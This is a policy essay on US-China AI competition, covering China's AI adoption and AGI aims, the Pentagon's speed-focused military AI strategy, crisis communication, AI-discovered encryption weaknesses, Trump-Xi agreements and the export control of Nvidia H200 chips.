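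Graylin reports that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has more than 100 million daily users. This figure can't be compared with a survey of American firms, and neither shows that national productivity has risen. The two economies also differ in how much they could gain from AI. Graylin cites World Bank figures that more than 60% of American workers are in jobs exposed to AI, compared with about 40% in China. Exposed jobs include both those that AI could improve and those it could replace.

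### "AI Plus" and the question of China's aims

China has made diffusion a national policy. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, named for adding AI to other sectors, such as manufacturing or health care. According to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, the council wants 70% of the country to use AI-powered devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants AI used in everything from farming to the methods of philosophical research, and it tells officials to tolerate mistakes while they experiment.

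ChinaTalk finds no objective way to measure the targets, although they look like a stated outcome. The targets may still change behaviour, because ambitious local officials will want to show Beijing that they are meeting them. A town could count as an adopter by putting a chatbot on a website that nobody visits. Market share presents the same danger in Washington.

The American plan mentions national security 24 times, while the Chinese plan mentions it once, in a passage on domestic governance, and does not discuss the armed forces. This suggests that the State Council wrote its plan mainly to change China's own economy, although according to ChinaTalk, China almost certainly has military plans for AI as well.

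Chan went further, telling Congress that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal and want AI to strengthen many industries and services. In the Brookings interview he called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously without organising policy around human-level AI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, senior China researchers at CSET, Toner's centre in Georgetown, disagree. Writing for the centre, they accept that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but say that it is also pursuing AGI by several routes, including large language models, brain-inspired AI and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

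Both sides can cite official documents. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented many of them in early 2025, in a debate between a believer and a sceptic.

| Chinese document or policy | Evidence that the aim is wide use | Evidence that AGI is also an aim |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Chan describes it as geared towards putting AI into industry and public services | It also promotes cutting-edge research |
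| Politburo statement, 2023 | A later *People's Daily* article explained the term it used as AI that can do several tasks | Top leaders called for the development of AI under a term that can mean AGI |
| Industry ministry's funding round | It aimed for data centres with just 1,024 advanced chips | The ministry listed "AGI" as a focus |
| Plans from Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong | They emphasise health care, government services and self-driving vehicles | They support research beyond language models, including brain-inspired AI |
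| "AI Plus", 2025 | It sets targets for adoption | Some leading Chinese scientists think AI in physical applications is the likeliest route to AGI |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cite a 2024 Communist Party resolution on reform, which they read as a programme for economic development and for overcoming China's technological weaknesses. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, Gong Ke, a Chinese professor who discussed "AI Plus" at Davos, said that the document does not mention AGI. *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes state-funded institutes in Wuhan that are testing an alternative route to AGI.

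Much of the dispute is over the meaning of one Chinese term, which can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" or the more modest "general-purpose AI". In an interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang said they had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They concluded that both countries were "talking the same endgame".

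Their finding shows that many Chinese writers connect the term with AGI, but not that the Politburo meant human-level AI when it used the term. According to an essay in High Capacity, Beijing's city government used the same term in AI measures that covered much the same topics as any other AI policy, such as computing power, data and applications.

Spending is better evidence of intent than vocabulary. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. But Chinese companies have less capital and face American export controls, so low spending could mean that they cannot afford to race to AGI, not that they don't want to. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate partly answers this objection by pointing out that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very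 large clusters, but spread them among many small ones.

The Chinese government has also been willing to slow its own developers. Graylin reports that when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing still required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it. A government whose top priority was reaching AGI first would probably have let them buy as many as they could, so Beijing evidently also cares about building up its own chip industry.

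On this evidence, Chan is right about the government's main priority, and Hannas and Chang are right that state money also supports research into AGI. ChinaTalk and Toner both judged that the sceptic had won the debate. ChinaTalk reached its verdict in early 2025 and listed signs that would change it, mainly the government or major investors concentrating resources on AGI. The question was still open in August 2026, when CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, offered four interpretations of whether and how far China was pursuing AGI.

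Some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's ultimate goal. They might reach it even if the government has not made it a national target. The government could then change its priorities quickly, since it can direct companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

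If the American government is racing because it believes Beijing already is, it should therefore be less sure of that belief. Toner doubts that Washington is organised around AGI either. The two governments may have more similar aims than is usually assumed. Both want their own economies to use more AI and foreigners to use their countries' AI. In "AI Plus", the State Council calls for open-source projects with "international influence", though Graylin argues that Chinese companies released their models mostly for commercial reasons.

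Competing for global market share creates more conflict than pursuing wide use at home. If 80% of the world relied mainly on the American stack, China could have at most 20%. That would rule out the "approximate parity" that one Chinese essay, summarised by Farquharson in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, recommends as China's aim. Use at home has no such limit. Small manufacturers in Iowa and Qinghai can become more productive in the same year without either having to lose a customer.

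## Military and cyber security outcomes

Two countries can both use AI to make their factories more productive, but only one can have the stronger armed forces. A government that aims for "military AI leadership" is therefore pursuing a goal that its rival has good reason to block. It could instead aim for a specific result, such as deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan, keeping hackers out of important networks or preventing an accidental war.

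Deterrence, network security and protection against accidental war need different tests. To deter an attack on Taiwan, the United States has to convince Beijing that an invasion would fail or bring unacceptable losses. AI can help to find ships and guide drones, but planners also need to know how many missiles and drones would survive a first strike and how long that supply would last. A year without an invasion might mean only that Beijing had no plan to invade, so officials have to rely heavily on exercises. Network security is easier to test, because a government can hire skilled attackers and see whether they get in. To test its protection against accidental war, it can rehearse a crisis, count the false alarms and time how long it takes to reach the other side. Armed forces with the best AI models could still run out of missiles in a week or be unable to reach Beijing in a crisis.

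### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, has an AI strategy that puts leadership first and aims for "Military AI Dominance". Secretary Pete Hegseth set it out in a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", which describes a race with no stated end. He also wrote that, for the department, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

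Hegseth turned this into requirements. He wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when they buy. The leaders of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" report every month on how quickly they deploy AI. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the policies that could hold up progress. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said such barriers "are now treated as operational risks".

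It is hard to tell what outcome the speed is meant to achieve. The memorandum mentions neither China nor Taiwan, although its classified annexes may. Project Grant comes closest to having a stated outcome. It is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but Hegseth did not say whom it should deter, or from doing what. Open Arsenal's task is clearer: to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". That would be useful in a war over Taiwan, and might help to deter one if Beijing knew about it. Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", which could show results if officials first define the mission, but he gave the most detail on measures of speed and use.

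There is a good case for speed in some of this work. Commercial models improve every few months, and a two-year approval process would leave soldiers with obsolete software. But Hegseth gave a single answer to whether speed is worth the risk, and the right answer depends on what the AI does. If a model that drafts supply orders makes a mistake, a clerk can correct it, so a long delay for testing would probably do more harm than good. But suppose that three more months of testing would cut the chance of a model for identifying incoming aircraft causing a disaster from 2% to 0.5%. Waiting is then worthwhile unless three months without the system would raise the chance of an equally bad defeat by more than 1.5 percentage points. These figures are invented, but anyone who decides to skip the tests has to make some assumption about both how much testing would reduce the risk of disaster and how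 much delay would raise the risk of defeat.

The department also wants to keep crises with its rivals under control, which speed could make harder. According to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), Alvaro Smith, the official responsible for China policy, told a Chinese general that Washington wanted more contact between the two militaries to support "crisis deconfliction and de-escalation". Hegseth sent his memorandum less than four weeks later. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Smith was still pursuing the same goal in July 2026 and credited Hegseth's leadership with "actively repairing a once broken military-to-military channel". The memorandum does not explain what officers should do when this goal conflicts with the department's aim of moving faster than its rivals.

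### The security dilemma

Political scientists have long studied the security dilemma, in which states can frighten each other without meaning to. A state that feels unsafe buys weapons to defend itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are for defence, so it buys weapons too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up spending more without being safer, and this can happen even if neither wants to attack.

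Suppose the United States places AI-guided drones near Taiwan to make an invasion harder. Chinese planners may ask whether the same drones could strike ports on the mainland, and respond with more missiles. American planners then see more missiles pointing at Taiwan and order more drones. Chinese planners would be more fearful if they thought the United States was close to a decisive strategic advantage.

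AI makes it harder for countries to judge each other's intentions. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show how good a model is or what officers have told it to do. An AI tool that finds flaws in a country's own software can usually find them in a rival's too. Each side therefore has reason to assume the other has hostile aims, and even conciliatory steps can arouse suspicion. When Washington proposed talks on AI in the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

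The dilemma does not show that a country should disarm, because American restraint could encourage Beijing if it did intend to take Taiwan by force. But some measures are much less threatening than others, and a government with a stated outcome can look for the less threatening ones. Repairing the software of American power companies makes them harder to attack without putting anything in China at risk. Sea mines close to Taiwan's beaches threaten an invading fleet and little else. A government whose goal is to be ahead has less room to choose such measures, because part of its aim is for its rival to be weak.

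Believing in a race can also do harm even if the rival doesn't respond. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", not that the country would fall behind. A country that fields an unreliable weapon endangers its own soldiers even if no other country does the same. Scharre's argument directly opposes Hegseth's comparison of risks, and neither position can be right for every system.

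### An accident with less time to correct it

R. David Edelman, the former Obama official, worries more about a misunderstanding than about killer robots. In an example he gave Brookings, an aircraft comes down or an anti-aircraft system with "some AI layered in" goes wrong, and nobody can explain to the other side what happened. Countries have faced such accidents for decades, but AI could leave them less time to decide what to do and less time to talk, which he considers critical.

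Edelman adds a second problem, automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement over their own. Even a very accurate system can mislead them. Suppose an air-defence system examines 10,000 harmless aircraft for every hostile one. It recognises 99% of hostile aircraft and mistakes only 0.1% of harmless ones for hostile. It will raise about ten false alarms for every real one, so about 91% of its alarms will be false. An officer who knows only that the system is right about harmless aircraft 99.9% of the time might assume an alarm is almost certainly real.

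In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of American missiles and correctly judged it to be false. Edelman thinks that if Petrov had simply trusted the machine, probably none of us would be here. Petrov needed to doubt the warning and have a few minutes to act on that doubt. An officer using a faster system would not have those minutes, and would be less likely to doubt the system if it had a reputation for accuracy.

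Edelman also gives a reason for hope. The United States has mostly kept the ability to respond to cyberattacks at a time and place of its choosing, often by means other than a cyberattack, even though people expected fifteen years ago that such attacks would force governments to make every decision at "network speed". Governments can decide to go slowly, although this is harder when missiles may be minutes away. A downed reconnaissance plane rarely requires an answer within the hour.

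Settling a military incident requires a way to communicate with the other side. After Chinese and American military aircraft collided near Hainan island in 2001, diplomats settled the matter, but China-US Focus describes the process as "full of twists and turns" and attributes this to the lack of a mechanism for handling such incidents. In 2008 the two countries agreed to set up such a mechanism, the Defense Telephone Link. A later text, published by the USC US-China Institute, provides for them to notify each other of military crises over the link by audio or video.

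Governments do not always answer crisis hotlines. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon, Chinese defence officials refused a call from the American defence secretary (The Diplomat, 2023). The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* finds that Beijing repeatedly resisted wider military dialogue in those years, including over existing hotlines. How often and how quickly officials answer when relations are bad is a better test of crisis communication than the number of hotlines.

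### The encryption findings of December 2026

The American lead in AI bears more directly on cyber security. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Edelman partly supports this. He thinks AI may give defenders a major advantage, because many organisations have no full-time security experts and ship code full of holes that a model could find. But he points out that criminals can now produce convincing fake documents a thousand times faster with models that are merely "pretty good". Having a better model than China offers little protection against that.

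The events of early December are a harder case. On 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect America's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

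The National Security Agency (NSA) had already acted on 2 December, urging the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cyber security agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but that it too saw no immediate threat.

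People who favour staying ahead in general can fairly count this as evidence for their view. American companies found the weaknesses, so the US government heard first and could warn an ally. If hackers working for a hostile government had found the weaknesses first, they could have exploited them in secret, and the victims might not have known for months. The case also fits the argument that a lead brings benefits nobody can list in advance, since an official who had funded AI only for drones would not have got this warning.

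The warning itself did not make any network safer, because that requires engineers to replace the old encryption. An organisation that had finished the switch before December was safe from these weaknesses, whoever found them. The newer standards were ready because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could make them soon.

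For live systems, such as payments, adding a month to the lead reduces exposure as much as cutting a month from the switch to new encryption. Suppose American companies find a weakness eight months before anyone else, and a bank needs 20 months to replace its encryption. The bank is exposed for the last 12 of those months. If the lead were three months longer, or the replacement took three months less, it would be exposed for nine.

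A faster switch to new encryption protects secrets better than a longer lead in knowing about the weakness. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they learn of the weakness. A longer lead only delays when they can read those messages, while a faster switch leaves them fewer to read. If the information has to stay secret for ten years, three more months of lead are worth very little. This is the main reason to treat the switch as the policy that protects networks and the lead as a source of useful warning.

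Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, at most about seven months after the announcement. That is close to the six-to-nine-month lead that Dan Wang thought American models had over Chinese ones. Hospitals and small banks will probably need longer, so giving them money and engineers would do more to achieve the outcome than extending the lead by another month.

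The warning also depended on what the companies and the government chose to do with the discovery. An official who cared only about being ahead of China might have wanted to keep the weaknesses secret and use them to read Chinese messages. The NSA instead called publicly for a faster switch, which also alerted network managers in China. That was a sensible way to keep American networks safe, but not to gain the largest possible advantage in spying.

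No one can treat the switch to post-quantum encryption as final. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate attack that one of its models had found on certain problems related to lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of that encryption. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) that the attack did not break the American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue the switch. Organisations would be wise to build systems whose encryption they can replace again without another long project.

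### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China share some interest in network security, since both lose if criminals can break into banks, but each also wants to spy on the other. Their interests over Taiwan are closer to pure conflict. Both have reason to avoid an accidental war, because neither would gain from a war it had not chosen. These shared interests help explain why the two governments could make agreements about AI in 2026 while competing hard over the technology.

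Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in Beijing in May. The talks planned after it were to be the first on AI between the two governments under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two leaders also promised a relationship of "strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by stability.

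Trump and Xi began their September talks at the White House far apart on AI. Trump posted that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They still agreed to a Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to a channel for communicating about incidents. *Xi-Trump Talks* (Pandey, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue. CBS News reported that both governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

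The next announcements followed a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

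| What the two sides agreed | Who has described it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI (September) | Both governments | What, if anything, it can decide |
| A channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump, in an interview | What the guardrails are |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent, in an interview | What counts as "involved" and as a "major" action |

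These are political promises. Neither government presented them as a treaty or announced inspections or penalties. Both governments announced the two September agreements, so the evidence for them is firmer than for the promise about military decisions, which rests mainly on Bessent's account. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep AI under human control, but its account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

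Trump was clearer about what he refused. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and he said he would not allow strong regulation. Any guardrails will therefore have to be narrow enough that he does not regard them as regulation.

Narrow agreements may also last longer. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on earlier arrangements such as the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The incident channel fits this description better than a dialogue about all the risks and benefits of AI. The two governments could make it useful by settling what Berkowitz found unclear in September, starting with a short list of incidents each would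 report, such as an AI agent from one country breaking into the other's power grid.

Bessent said that the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He is right that both countries can avoid an accidental war without either falling behind. A country also gains from keeping people in charge of its own weapons even if its rival does not, because those people can stop its mistakes. But competition can weaken the promise without anyone openly breaking it. Hegseth's managers have to report how long their operations take, and they can shorten them by giving the person who approves each action less time. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each. That officer is still "involved" in every decision, so to learn whether the promise has any effect, inspectors would have to ask how often officers in that position refuse approval.

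## One chip sale judged by four different goals

American officials decide one licence at a time whether Nvidia may sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy one of these chips, the H200. Whether that was wise depends on what chip controls are meant to achieve, and officials have stated several goals since 2022.

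The H200 is a data-centre processor that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and the H200 does many of these calculations at once while moving data quickly in and out of memory. Developers link thousands of these chips to train a model, then use them to run it for customers. Nvidia also has better chips, which the United States still bars it from selling to China.

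To export a listed chip to China, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. For chips as good as the H200, the bureau used to apply a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refused. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally advanced chips for Americans. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples.

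These terms cover only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through America on its way to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff when the chip enters America, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Chips and the machines that make them

The United States also controls the machines and software that chipmakers need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced these controls on the same day as those on chips. Chinese-owned factories would normally be unable to get American equipment for making processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, while factories owned by multinational companies would be reviewed case by case.

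Helen Toner told 80,000 Hours that a government considering an export control should ask what the buyer will do instead. A country that cannot buy American light bulbs will buy them elsewhere. But only one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and American companies supply most chip-design software. Toner sees a solid case for controlling these tools because China cannot easily replace them and so stays dependent on American chips. Her research centre, CSET, reached this conclusion in 2019 and helped inform the later controls, so she is partly defending her own centre's advice.

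Toner finds controls on chips harder to judge, and complains that the argument about them has distracted officials from enforcing the controls on chipmaking machines. The two sets of controls can work against each other. If Washington withholds the machines but sells the chips, Chinese companies have reason to keep buying from Nvidia. If it withholds both, Chinese developers have less computing power, but Chinese chipmakers gain customers who have no other supplier.

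### How the stated purpose changed

In Toner's account, the purpose of the chip controls has shifted twice. Officials first talked about weapons and human rights abuses. Observers soon noticed that drones use small chips, not data-centre processors, and that facial recognition doesn't need a huge cluster. People then said the controls were about China's ability to build very advanced AI, which Toner thinks makes more sense. By 2025 the purpose had become a larger share of the chip market, the goal David Sacks gave. Toner partly blames a political consensus that amounted to "China bad", which let people support anything that hurt China.

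The official texts of October 2022 support the first part of this account. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said his aim was to keep technology with military uses from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) listed autonomous weapons, radar, jamming, nuclear weapons design and the surveillance of citizens. The list partly answers the objection about drones, because simulating a nuclear explosion can take a very large computer. The bureau said it would not control only sales to the army because China was deliberately combining civilian and military research, so an exporter often could not tell what a product was for.

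The 2022 rule also addressed advanced AI. Officials cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wanted to limit its ability to "further develop AI", but only for uses that harmed American interests. A year later, they still described the chips as critical for military advantage, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

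The emphasis had changed by the last week of the Biden administration, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the chip controls worldwide and added controls on the parameters of certain advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries that accepted security conditions buy the chips to train it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that officials also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law.

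Toner's last purpose, market share, is harder to find in the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the H200 policy of January 2026 by the need to maintain America's "technological superiority", without mentioning market share or explaining how selling chips to China would maintain that superiority. In November 2026, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) returned to the earlier purposes. Officials wanted to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced models and named weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. Yet the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

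Toner is right about how the public argument changed, but the official texts added newer purposes without dropping the older ones. An official handling an H200 application in December 2026 could find a reason in those texts to approve or refuse it.

### What happened to the H200

Beijing had begun to discourage purchases before Trump approved any H200 sales. In September 2025 it told China's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to Axios. Toner thought this might be a bargaining position, since other governments knew that Trump liked to make deals. Toner also noticed that Beijing's stance seemed to persuade Americans to let Chinese companies buy the chips.

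Washington later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing let in only some of the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported on 6 November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle was Chinese import approval. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be about a sixth of the stockpile.

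Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, that quarter's sales would have raised about $600 million for the US government.

The stockpile is more than half as large as the estimated one million AI chips that China added in 2024. Beijing can turn away so many H200s partly because Chinese chipmakers supplied 41% of the home market in 2025. But that figure measures sales made while both governments were restricting competing chips, so it does not show how many chips Chinese factories could make or whether those chips could replace 600,000 H200s.

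AI chips appear to be scarce in China. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that by late October a mainland price quote for a server with eight H200s was about three times its level a year earlier, though perhaps nobody paid it. The effect on Chinese laboratories is harder to see. Their best models remain within months of America's, despite the large American advantage in computing power. The controls may have kept the gap between the models from closing, but American companies also have more money to spend on chips, and comparing models cannot separate the two causes.

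Some American chips may reach China illegally, though the reports cited here don't give a reliable total. The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly sent on to China. If a fifth of those chips by value had gone there, they would have matched Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026) reports that Huang now believes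 smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing any. They already needed a licence to acquire restricted chips abroad, but they could rent time on chips that someone else owned. Megaspeed supplied computing power this way from data centres in Southeast Asia. The November rule is meant to stop this by requiring a licence for any data centre in the world whose advanced American chips provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

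The bureau exempted computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays. This makes sense if the aim is to delay advanced models, but less sense if the aim is to limit China's overall computing power, because a company that rents American chips for its recommendations can use its own chips for something else.

### Four verdicts on one application

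Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company for use in China. The bureau could judge the application by any of four goals.

If the goal is to deny chips for weapons and surveillance, the buyer matters more than the number of chips. Officials should refuse a company that works closely with the army or the police. Refusing other buyers would add little protection if weapons designers need only a few hundred chips, since they could probably get them from the large number already in China. Running advanced models for intelligence work might take many more chips, and refusing more buyers would then do more good. CSET's analysts have studied almost 3,000 Chinese military contracts and tenders for AI to learn who supplies the army. Similar documents might show whether American chips are becoming rarer in military projects.

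The goal of delaying the buyer's frontier models is a reason to refuse the sale, although the length of the delay depends on how many chips the buyer already has. If a laboratory has 20,000 similar chips and a training run would take 90 days, another 10,000 could cut it to 60. If the laboratory already has 100,000, the same purchase would cut a 90-day run only to about 82 days. These figures assume the work divides perfectly among the chips, which it rarely does, so the real savings would be smaller.

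An official who wants China to stay dependent on American chips should approve the sale, provided that the controls on chipmaking machines hold. Every H200 bought in place of a Huawei chip deprives Huawei of money and experience. The approval fails if Huawei still sells as many chips as before.

The goal of holding more computing power at home can mean two things. If it means the total amount in the United States, the January conditions largely protect it, because Nvidia may not make American customers wait. Refusing the sale would not raise that total if no American customer wanted the chips. If the goal means having a larger multiple of China's computing power, any sale that adds to China's total works against it. If America has 700 units and China has 100, selling China 10 more cuts the American advantage from 7 times to about 6.4. If American customers also bought 20 new units, the advantage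 would still fall to about 6.5. The bureau's limit of one chip for China for every two shipped to American customers therefore allows the advantage to shrink.

| Goal | Verdict on the sale | Measure of success | Finding that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips for weapons and surveillance | Refuse buyers with military or police ties; other refusals may add little | Fewer Chinese military and police projects use American chips | The projects still get American chips, or do as well with Chinese ones |
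| Delay the training of frontier models | Refuse | Months by which Chinese laboratories postpone large training runs for lack of chips | Laboratories keep to their schedules with fewer chips, or rent the same power abroad |
| Keep China dependent on American chips | Approve, while withholding the machines | Chinese chipmakers sell fewer chips and improve more slowly than they would without the imports | Chinese companies buy H200s and still take every chip Huawei can make |
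| Hold more computing power at home | Refuse if Americans want the chips, or if the aim is a larger multiple of China's power | American computing power, in total and as a multiple of China's | Chips withheld from China never reach an American data centre |

The 25% tariff fits none of the four goals well. If the chips would help a rival build dangerous AI, $600 million is poor compensation. If the aim is to outsell Huawei, the tariff makes American chips more expensive or leaves Nvidia with less money. Axios raised a similar objection in 2025 to the government's earlier demand for a cut of export sales.

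### The orders that Huawei would lose

Dario Amodei and Sriram Krishnan disagreed about selling chips to China at an Axios event in September 2025, before Trump approved the H200 sale. Amodei argued that selling even older generations of chips is self-defeating, even if the goal is for most of the world to use American AI, because the chips can improve Chinese models that then compete with American ones. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from companies such as Huawei and slow their technological progress.

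Both arguments depend on how many orders for Chinese chips the buyer would cancel. Suppose a company buys 100 H200s, each of which does the work of two Huawei chips. If it cancels no Huawei orders, China gains the computing power of 100 H200s and Huawei loses nothing, so the sale does the harm Amodei fears without the benefit Krishnan expects. If it cancels orders for 200 Huawei chips, China gains no computing power and Huawei loses 200 sales, which is the result Krishnan wants. If it cancels orders for 50, China gains the equivalent of 75 H200s and Huawei loses 50 sales.

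China's chip shortage favours Amodei's argument. Companies that are short of chips are likely to buy H200s in addition to Huawei's chips, and if they cancel any Huawei orders, Huawei can sell those chips to someone else. Krishnan could reply that imports would still force Huawei to lower its prices, but Beijing can use its national chip fund to replace some of the lost income.

The best evidence for Krishnan's view is that Beijing has kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies want, apparently because it fears that buying them would hold back China's chip industry. Chinese officials could be wrong about that, but they know more about Huawei's orders than anyone in Washington.

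Rob Wiblin asked Toner how it could be clever for America to withhold chips and also for China to refuse them. One answer is that the two governments may care about different periods. Refusing H200s leaves China with less computing power now but may give it a stronger chip industry in ten years. An American who expects the next two years of AI to be decisive should be pleased that the chips are stuck in Hong Kong, while one who worries about the 2030s should want Beijing to allow the chips in.

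### Disagreements about goals and about facts

Whether to prioritise the next two years or the next ten depends partly on how quickly AI will advance, which is a factual question. It also depends on how much risk to accept in each period, which data on chip sales cannot settle. Data also cannot settle whether America should care more about its total computing power or about the ratio of its computing power to China's.

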